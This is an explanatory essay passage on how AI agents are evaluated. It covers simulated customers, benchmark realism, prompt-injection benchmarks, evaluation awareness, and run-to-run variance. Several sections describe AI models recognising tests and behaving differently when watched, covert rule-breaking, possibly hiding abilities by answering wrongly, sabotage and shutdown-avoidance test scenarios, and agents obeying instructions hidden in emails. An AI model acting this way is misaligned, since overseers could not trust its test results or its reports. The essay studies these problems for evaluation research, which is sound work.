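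Forecasts based on conversations about two years old were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts from the older conversations were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a fairly weak signal, but any signal from conversations that old is surprising.

Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some of the misbehaviours are hard to recognise without it. When the graders could not see the reasoning, the average error for those misbehaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear whether the approach would work for other companies' models, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT.

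### Simulated customers make the job easier

In OpenAI's method, real people wrote every user message and the model under test added a single reply. A single reply is not enough to test the refund agent, because a customer's reaction to one answer affects what the agent does next. Evaluators often produce these reactions with a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the person talking to the system under test.

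*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared people with language models that simulate users. It used τ-bench, a benchmark with 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In each task, the customer gets written instructions such as "return the air purifier", and a program checks the final state of the database. The researchers recruited 451 people online to play the customers and had 31 language models play the same ones. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent throughout.

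The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. With most general-purpose models as customers, its success rate was higher, at up to 77.8%. The agent failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the most favourable simulators. It succeeded less often with four models trained by their developers specifically to imitate users than with humans. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

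The transcripts suggest why most simulators are easier to serve than people. Asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only those, got a login error, tried again with a username, and later couldn't say which order was meant. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Only 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

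It would be natural to conclude that simulators need to sound more like people. But the study contains some evidence that style and outcomes come apart. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and averaged the gap in success rates:

gap = Σ (n_b / N) · |success with simulator − success with people| in group b

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. The gap between separate batches of people, measured this way, was 8.1 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was 9.6 points, the smallest of the 16 simulators in the paper's main comparison, although its style was among the least human. Instructing another simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration made it less polite, as intended, but widened its gap on a set of 50 tasks from 18 points to 29. A judge in a discriminator test would spot GPT-4o quickly, but that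 would not matter much for this purpose.

The success rates depend on τ-bench's automatic check, which participants often disagreed with. They judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have misjudged the airline's rules, but other researchers have also found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

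Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one agent, so their results show that simulators can give an inaccurate success rate, but not whether simulators would rank several agents incorrectly. The researchers suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same.

### Customers who leave

The 451 participants were also role-playing. Someone instructed to return an air purifier doesn't own one, so they won't decide halfway through that the refund isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real sales conversations, in which a language model sold a Chinese matchmaking company's services to parents looking for a partner for their child. In total, 793 of the parents paid.

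Chen cut conversations off at several points and had a simulator write the parent's next message. Another language model then rated how close the parent seemed to buying in the real and simulated messages, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 points higher for those who never did. In one case, the parent had written "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?" Parents who never paid resisted in 25% of their real messages, but in 13.5% of the simulated ones.

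Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The messages for non-buyers were now only 0.10 steps too keen, but those for buyers were 0.19 steps too reluctant, so the difference between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that simulators can learn to act uninterested but not who should act that way, and that instructions can't fix this.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Even a perfect simulator would show a difference of this kind, because the conversation so far doesn't always reveal how it will end. Suppose that at some point half the parents are about to leave and half are about to buy, and nothing they have written shows which. A perfect simulator would leave half the time. It would buy too often compared with the parents who left, and too rarely compared with those who bought.

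Chen argues that the simulator has all the information the parent has, since both have read the same conversation, but the parent also knows whether she can afford the service. The instructed simulator shows the pattern we would expect if it were right on average. When parents who paid and parents who didn't are weighted by their real shares (28% paid), its error is about 0.02 steps.

The first simulator did overstate parents' interest, by about 0.31 steps with the same weighting. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. The simulation would therefore inflate a pushy agent's results more than a restrained one's, and a company using it to choose between them could rank them wrongly.

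The study is a single-author preprint covering one company, and it looked at only one message at a time. Language models assigned all the stages, although the same pattern appeared in a subset of 150 conversations judged by a model from a different family. Its broad finding that simulated users are too cooperative fits the Carnegie Mellon results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also compares simulated and human users on τ-bench, found a gap in success rates of about 15 points that varied with task difficulty, according to Chen's summary.

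### Do more realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour?

If cooperative customers and tidy tools make an agent's job easier, agents should look safer in less realistic tests. Li and colleagues report this pattern across safety benchmarks. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging software inside containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even though the users' requests were harmless. In ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, the failure rate was 23.9%.

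These figures are not comparable, however. The 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu's study, while 50% to 86% is the range across all agents in OpenAgentSafety. The OpenAgentSafety rate also counts only tasks in which something unsafe could happen. ToolEmu has 144 cases and scores them with a language model, whereas OpenAgentSafety has 356 longer tasks and combines a language model with fixed rules. The ToolEmu study dates from 2024 and OpenAgentSafety from 2026, so they tested different agents. Any of these differences could produce a gap of this size, even if realism had no effect.

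The tests that Li and colleagues ran themselves allow a better comparison, because they used the same models on each benchmark. Two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. Li and colleagues class AgentDojo as the more realistic. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. On InjecAgent, ten of the twelve models never obeyed the attacker, and the other two did so in 2% and 42% of cases.

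The direction of the result fits the claim, but the attacks and surrounding tasks still differ. InjecAgent's attacks worked on GPT-4 24% to 47% of the time. Newer models may have learned to resist that style of attack, in which case InjecAgent is more outdated than unrealistic.

Realism can also push the measured rate down. WASP, the only one of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues class as live, tests agents that browse the web. Its developers coined the phrase "security by incompetence" for agents that start to follow an attacker's instructions but aren't capable enough to carry them out. On a mock website with only three buttons, those agents would have succeeded. Evaluators therefore can't correct a result from a simple environment by adding a standard margin, because they don't know whether realism would raise or lower the rate. To isolate the effect of realism, someone would have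 to run the same agents on the same tasks with the same scoring, and change only the environment.

### Same robot, same task

Roboticists do run such paired comparisons. The simulator SIMPLER comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which also proposed a way to score how well a simulator ranks control programs. An ordinary rank correlation treats all misorderings alike, although swapping two programs of nearly equal skill does little harm. SIMPLER's developers therefore weight each mistake by what it would cost. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of program i:

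violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0

mean maximum rank violation = average over all i of the largest violation(i, j)

Suppose three programs succeed 80%, 60% and 58% of the time in deployment. A simulator that gives 50%, 28% and 30% ranks the last two in the wrong order. A program's worst violation is the largest difference in deployment success rate between it and any program it is misranked against, so the worst violations here are 0, 2 and 2 points, with a mean of 1.3. A second simulator that gives 40%, 45% and 30% misranks only the first two programs, but their deployment rates differ by 20 points, so the mean is 13.3. A developer who trusted the second simulator would pick a program that fails twice as often as the best one.

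Later studies have used this measure alongside ordinary correlations. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual correlation coefficient is unstable when the programs have similar real success rates. *H2RBench* (2026) compares simulated and real success for 16 combinations of method and task, pooled because four methods per task are too few for a stable figure.

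Pooling results across tasks has the same problem as the 0.91 in OpenAI's study. If one task is easy and another hard, both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within every task. H2RBench also reports the rank violation for each task, which guards against this.

*AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER's predictions with results on real robots and found mixed agreement. Simulated success matched real success well for opening a drawer. But for putting a toy eggplant in a sink, a control program called Open-π0 did very badly in simulation and succeeded most of the time on the real robot. *AutoEval*'s explanation is that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some programs more than others. If so, a simulator that predicts results well for several older programs may not do so for a new one. A developer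 who trusted the simulator on the basis of those older programs would have wrongly rejected Open-π0 for the eggplant task.

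## What happens when the system can tell the test from deployment?

The simulated shop described earlier gave every order a number divisible by seven. Order numbers don't affect refunds, so this is harmless unless the refund agent learns the pattern and is more careful when it sees such a number. In that case, the test no longer shows how the agent treats real customers.

Evaluators have to judge fidelity by what the system under test can detect, as well as by what people notice. A person who reads a few transcripts may find them convincing, but the model processes every order number, file path and tool description, and may have learned from published tests what tests tend to look like. Researchers call a system's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

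### Identifying a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to identify a test, may mention that it seems to be in one, and may behave differently because of it. Each of these needs its own measurement.

| Question | How evaluators measure it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model identify a test when asked? | Show it transcripts from tests and from real use, and ask which are which | Whether it would think of this during its work |
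| Does it say so unprompted? | Search its reasoning and messages for remarks about being in a test | Whether it recognises tests without mentioning them |
| Does it behave differently? | Make it more or less convinced that it is in a test, and compare what it does | Whether it would react the same way in other tasks |

Asking a model to identify tests probably overstates how often it recognises them during its work, because the question directs its attention to the clues, while counting its unprompted remarks about being tested probably gives too low a figure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two measures as rough upper and lower bounds, which were far apart for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model very rarely remarked that it was in a test, but when the researchers showed it one of its tests next to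 a real conversation, it ranked the test as more realistic only about 1% of the time.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness in open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. Some of the other correlations may be real, but these results don't justify using one measure in place of another.

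The damage to a test result depends on two gaps. The recognition gap is how much more often the agent believes it is in a test during testing than during deployment. The behaviour gap is how much more often it misbehaves when it doesn't believe this than when it does. If the agent's belief is the only thing that makes the two settings differ, then

deployment rate − test rate = recognition gap × behaviour gap

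Suppose the refund agent pays 1 unjustified refund per 1,000 conversations when it believes it is in a test, and 5 per 1,000 otherwise. It believes it is in a test in 90% of test conversations and 5% of real ones. The test then shows 1.4 unjustified refunds per 1,000, and the shop concludes that the agent is within its limit of 3. The real rate is 4.8. The difference of 3.4 is the recognition gap (0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85) times the behaviour gap (5 − 1 = 4).

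The test result is accurate if the model can't tell the test from deployment, or if it behaves the same whichever it believes it is in. By questioning the model and reading its unprompted remarks, evaluators can get only a rough estimate of how well it tells the two apart. To learn how much its behaviour depends on what it believes, they need an experiment that changes that belief.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests, replays and real use

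Williams and colleagues examined how recognisable three kinds of GPT-5.2 trajectory were: real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations, and traditional tests. In the replays, GPT-5.2 rewrote the last reply in its own earlier conversations. The traditional tests included a mathematics competition, programming problems, and alignment tests for scheming or cheating.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, read each finished trajectory and classified whether it came from a test. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how the model's work is overseen.

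| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| GPT-5.2 reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

For the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

The detector's results put a lower limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two settings. For traditional tests, the limit is 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.94. For replays, the detector's rate must lie between 2.1% and 14.0%, so this detector can't establish a lower limit above about 0.09, though a better one might.

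These figures matter because a model could in principle use the same clues to decide how to behave. If a model misbehaved only when it took a conversation to be real, and could tell as well as this detector, the traditional tests would understate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of at least 86. In those tests it would misbehave in at most 1.1% of the cases where it otherwise would, compared with 94.6% in deployment. Replays would understate the rate by less than a tenth. This example is a worst case and not a finding about GPT-5.2.

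The detector relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The detector flagged nearly all of the alignment tests, but in at most about a quarter of them GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested. Evaluators who looked only for such statements would have concluded that the model had not noticed most of these tests.

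### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

A mathematics competition differs from ordinary ChatGPT use in both content and presentation, so OpenAI's comparison can't show which of the two made the tests recognizable. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of content and presentation in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and wanted to know whether a model used as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research.

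They built their test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In Petri, a language model called the auditor plays the user and invents the tools' responses. It often invents suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses. The researchers therefore recorded the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to its model, and imitated its tools and the way it manages a conversation. They then compared three sets of transcripts:

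- **Real use:** the institute's own work with Claude Code.
- **Reruns:** the same tasks, which a language model had summarised, carried out again in the test software.
- **Sabotage scenarios:** invented research tasks in the same test software, with opportunities to do the work badly on purpose.

Real use and the reruns have the same tasks, so a model can only tell them apart by the environment. If it can't tell them apart but can recognise the sabotage scenarios, it must be recognising those scenarios by their tasks.

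When the researchers showed Claude models a real transcript and a rerun and asked which was the test, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. By the formula for paired comparisons, 62% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.13, give or take sampling error. Scores below 50% aren't entirely reassuring either, because a model that is reliably wrong is detecting a difference but misinterpreting it. The models did recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often citing how unusually sensitive and high-stakes the situations were.

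A weakness of the comparison is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each model judged reruns it had produced itself. For the other models, the two transcripts in a pair therefore differed in author as well as environment.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so its silence is weak evidence of what it recognised.

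Newer models seem harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues started each test with the first message from one of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then had the model under test compare the test session with the original. Even with the better of two techniques for making tests realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ranked the test as more realistic less than 20% of the time. Since the task was the same in both sessions, the models were recognizing the test from its environment.

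Better engineering could remove such clues, but it can't remove the clues in the task. Suppose the shop wants to know what its agent does when it discovers that the payment log is off and nobody would notice a false refund. This happens 10 times a year in real shops, and evaluators stage it 10,000 times. Even if every staged version is a perfect copy, an agent in this situation is in a test with probability

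10,000 / (10,000 + 10) ≈ 99.9%

An agent that has learned roughly how often a situation occurs in tests and in deployment can work out whether it is being tested without finding any flaw in the test environment. Evaluators could stage the situation less often, but then they would have fewer results.

Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of awareness doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. If the real situation would make the agent just as suspicious, the recognition gap for that situation is zero, and the test still represents deployment. The comparison has to be with real cases of the same kind, not with ordinary conversations where nothing is at stake. I would add the condition that the agent can't investigate further.

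 In a real shop, it might query the bank, get an answer that no test could produce, and stop being suspicious.

### Realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) introduced the realism win rate, which is how often a judge finds a test transcript more realistic than a real one. The measure builds on the UK institute's paired comparisons, and OpenAI used it for its simulated coding tools.

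They used pairs because other measures had proved unreliable. Relying on a model's unprompted remarks misses cases where it recognizes a test without saying so, while a judge that rates transcripts one at a time can mistake real use for a test. Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some real Claude Code sessions as tests.

The researchers tried the measure on five scenarios. In each, a coding agent has to fix a bug, but one of the automatic checks on its work is impossible to pass, and the user has forbidden the agent to change the checks. With ordinary Petri tests, the win rate was 4.6%. The win rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real instructions, tool definitions and codebases. The lower limit on total variation fell from about 0.70 to 0.19.

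The same materials hardly helped in a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% because the main obstacle was the task itself. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then raised it only to 19.3%.

A win rate of 50% would suggest that tests look as realistic as the real transcripts in the comparison, so the choice of those transcripts matters. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, conversations with harmful requests usually lost. A perfectly realistic test of a harmful request could therefore score well below 50%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by starting each test from a real coding session and comparing the test's win rate with the session's own. The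 size of any drop shows how much realism the test has lost.

The judge can also distort the result. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* (Menon and Aranguri, 2026) found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. Moving the test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

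Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of being shown second, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, which looks like perfect realism. With the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave the tests win rates of 28% to 45%. But when it scored transcripts one at a time, no test had a higher average score than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. The study used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, but it shows that a high win rate may reflect a poor judge.

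### EvalDetectBench

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different models identify tests when asked. Its 746 trajectories, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, include ordinary chats and longer tasks in which an agent uses tools.

Each of twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

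The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. The AUROC is an accuracy on random pairs, so by the earlier formula, 0.89 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.53.

The study also found two ways such measurements go wrong, one of which is the choice of questions. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, which lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model from a list of 20.

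The other problem is that scores depend on which model produced the real transcripts. In an experiment where six models each judged real conversations that all six had produced, which model had produced a conversation explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have explained none. All the judges rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. A collection that mixes transcripts from different models can therefore make one model look better than another at spotting tests when the difference is in writing style.

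This affects replayed conversations too. When the researchers had a model rewrite up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the original author's influence remained. In OpenAI's awareness experiment, GPT-5.2 had written all the earlier replies itself. Before a launch, an older model will have written those replies, so the new model may recognise the replays more easily, though the difference is probably smaller between two models from the same company.

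All these measurements assume that a model answers honestly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that nobody has tested this assumption. A high score shows that a model can identify tests, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, because the model could be deliberately answering wrongly to hide the ability.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, in which case recognition does not distort the results. Some experiments support this. When Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often. But even at the higher rate, the judge could still pick out the test about two times in three, and the researchers acknowledge that models may change their behaviour only when they are nearly certain which setting they are in.

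*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. According to its summary, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their benchmark results. In a similar experiment, however, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning included a statement that they were in a test. Some of the improvement developers measure after training a model not to scheme may therefore come from the model recognising the test. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that reasoning about being in a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark.

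The positive results refute the general claim that recognition is harmless. These experiments kept the scenario the same and changed only the model's reasoning, so differences between scenarios can't explain the effect. The experiments don't show how large the effect is in other models, and inserted text may influence a model differently from a suspicion it forms itself.

Recognising a test can make a model look safer, but the model might also behave worse because nobody can come to harm in a simulation. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied from model to model. Evaluators therefore have no standard correction to apply.

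Making a test more realistic and comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of a model suspecting a test either. When Ahlqvist and colleagues refined their tests for realism, troubling behaviour became more common in three models and less common in GPT-5.5. But the refined tests also contained subtler requests and put less pressure on the models, which could have changed their behaviour even if they never suspected a test.

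Effects that leave no trace in a model's reasoning are the hardest to find. Researchers have trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program expects, to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes runs in which this model added the hints without mentioning a test. Evaluators therefore can't correct a result simply by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. Because the model was trained to behave this way, these runs don't show how common silent effects are in ordinary models.

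## How much control over inputs does a test need?

The clearest experiments on evaluation awareness kept the scenario fixed and changed only the model's reasoning. Evaluators need the same kind of control for many other questions. How much they need depends on what they want to claim about the model in deployment. They must be able to create the conditions in which that claim could be false, and repeat them often enough to measure how often it is.

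| What evaluators set | Example in the refund shop | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | An order split into two parcels, only one of them delivered | Whether the agent refunds both |
| Requests | The same complaint with and without an order number | Whether the agent guesses which order the customer means |
| Simulated people | A customer who insists four times | Whether persistence wins an unjustified refund |
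| Tool failures | A timeout just after the money has left | Whether the agent pays twice |
| Attacks | A courier's note with a hidden instruction to refund everything | Whether the agent obeys it |
| Timing | A parcel that arrives while the customer is typing | Whether the agent relies on an outdated status |
| Resets | A fresh copy of the database for every conversation | Whether a failure began in this conversation or an earlier one |

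Resets between runs are easy to overlook. If one run leaves a refund in the ledger, the agent may refuse the next customer because the ledger already shows a refund for that order. The failure rate then falls even though the agent's judgement hasn't improved. A reset has to cover everything the agent can change, including any notes it keeps between conversations.

Simulated people are harder to control than a database, because a language model playing a customer may forget its instructions or invent facts. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a customer-service benchmark, reduces this problem by giving the simulated user tools to check and change the environment's shared state. In the refund shop, a simulated customer could look up whether the parcel is on the doorstep instead of making up an answer.

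The agent's behavior also limits which situations evaluators can produce. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) explains that once the driving program is fixed, evaluators have little control over the car's own movements, so they can't fully recreate a recorded accident. Similarly, a shop testing an agent may plan for the customer to lie in the fifth message, but the agent may settle the matter after two. Evaluators can start from a prepared transcript that already contains four exchanges, but the agent might not have produced that history itself.

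### How much of the range a test covers

Singh and colleagues recommend judging the range of conditions evaluators can set by inspecting the scenario generator, the limits of its settings, and its library of faults and attacks. Reviewers also need the list of completed runs to judge how much of that range a test covered.

Suppose the shop's generator offers 5 order statuses, 4 value bands, 6 customer stories, 3 levels of persistence and 4 payment behaviours. That makes 1,440 combinations, or 72,000 conversations at 50 runs each, so the shop will probably run only a selection. It might cover every pair of settings, such as a split order with a payment timeout. This takes at least 30 scenarios, since each of the 6 stories has to appear with each of the 5 statuses. The tests could still miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once.

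There is no agreed measure of coverage. The simplest is the share of the agent's tools that appear in at least one scenario. By this measure, the generator in *Agent Seer* (2026) covered every tool in six sets of 14 to 56 tools, but only 56% of the tools in a set of 64. A high share means little, because a single ordinary refund marks the payment tool as covered.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) sets a stricter standard for good coverage, requiring structurally different sequences of tool calls. Evaluators can count the distinct runs of two or three consecutive calls, or the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Both measures distinguish "look up order, pay" from "look up order, pay, time out, pay again". But the important difference for the refund claim is between an honest customer and a liar, and neither measure detects it if the agent makes the same calls for both.

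Evaluators can also divide the range of settings into regions and count how many the test reached, as in *DiCriTest* (2025). The count depends on where they draw the boundaries. If they put all orders above 100 euros in one region, a single 120-euro order covers that region.

*AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage into one number by taking their geometric mean:

overall coverage = (C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄ × C₅)^(1/5)

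One of the five kinds of coverage is the share of intended language models that evaluators tested with the agent. If any kind of coverage is zero, the total is zero, which is sensible. But the total is still 0.72 if evaluators tested only one of five intended models and covered everything else fully. The five separate figures are therefore more useful than the total for judging a deployment claim.

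### Large scenario sets with small differences

A scenario set can be large but narrow. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving test that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking, a gap that more weather variations would not fill.

*AgentMercury* (2026), a system that generates business tasks for agents, documents partial redundancy of this kind. In its collection, 8.3% of the tasks have a near-twin, meaning another task with an almost identical numerical representation (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum). Only 17% of the near-twin pairs came from the same environment, so most of the repetition seems to come from templates shared between environments. The number of tools per task also takes only five values (10, 14, 18, 22 and 26). The collection still varies widely overall, but it contains fewer different situations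 than its size suggests.

Similar test inputs are not always redundant. Two refund conversations may be identical except that one order cost 99 euros and the other 101, which matters if refunds above 100 euros need approval. Wording can matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

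Evaluators can look for redundancy in the results instead. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) ran 16 systems on many benchmarks and picked tasks one at a time, looking for tasks whose results correlated at less than 0.7 with those already picked. About 70% of the tasks in CyberGym were independent by this standard. HumanEvalFix and ResearchCodeBench reached the 0.7 threshold within the first few picks, so most of their tasks seem to measure the same ability.

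These shares are rough because correlations across 16 systems are noisy, and random variation between runs can make two equivalent tasks look independent. The method also measures redundancy only for ranking systems, so two tasks that rank systems identically could still expose different causes of failure.

### Why identical settings give different runs

A language model can give different outputs even when evaluators fix every input. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a short piece of text), and the software normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should in theory be identical.

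In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same input even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes this mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a total. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects how it splits up the sums. A request's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

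Thinking Machines sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the output no longer depended on how many requests the server processed together, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds instead of 26. Evaluators who reach a model through a company's servers usually can't make this change themselves.

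A small difference early in an agent's run can change the outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two agent programs at two temperature settings on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On one task at temperature 0, two trajectories were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They searched in different places, and only the second solved the task.

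Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the variation, and it could change the result. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. If the deployed agent uses the recommended setting, evaluators who choose 0 to make results repeatable are measuring a different system from the one deployed.

To check that a test is repeatable, evaluators therefore have to compare rates over many runs, not individual transcripts. They also need to save the model version, instructions, starting data and random seeds, since a supplier may change something between two rounds of testing. To compare two agents whose scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, the number of full runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level is about

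n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, σ was typically 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Repeated runs can also reveal failures that a single run misses. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. This measure is very sensitive to mistakes by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, because the figure for another model, Olmo-3-7B, was only 17.9%.

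### Changing one condition

Runs vary even when the conditions stay the same, so evaluators who change one condition need repeated runs under each version. Suppose the agent grants 4 unjustified refunds in 50 conversations about a 20-euro order, and 9 in 50 when the order costs 200 euros. A gap this large arises fairly often by chance. If the counts were 40 and 90 in 500, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Since only the price differs, the shop could then conclude that the price, or something the agent infers from it, causes the extra refunds. Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they replaced simulated customers with people.

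Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. If the agent pays too much only when an order is split and the customer insists, neither change alone will reveal the problem. Evaluators have to run all four combinations of the two conditions. Ten such conditions have 1,024 combinations, so evaluators need some idea of which conditions are likely to interact.

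### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, evaluators would need about 30 million conversations. But the failure may come from a situation that arises once in a million conversations and in which the agent fails one time in ten. Evaluators who can stage this situation 100 times will see about ten failures, but they need to know, or guess, which situation to stage.

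A test with no failures also gives a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

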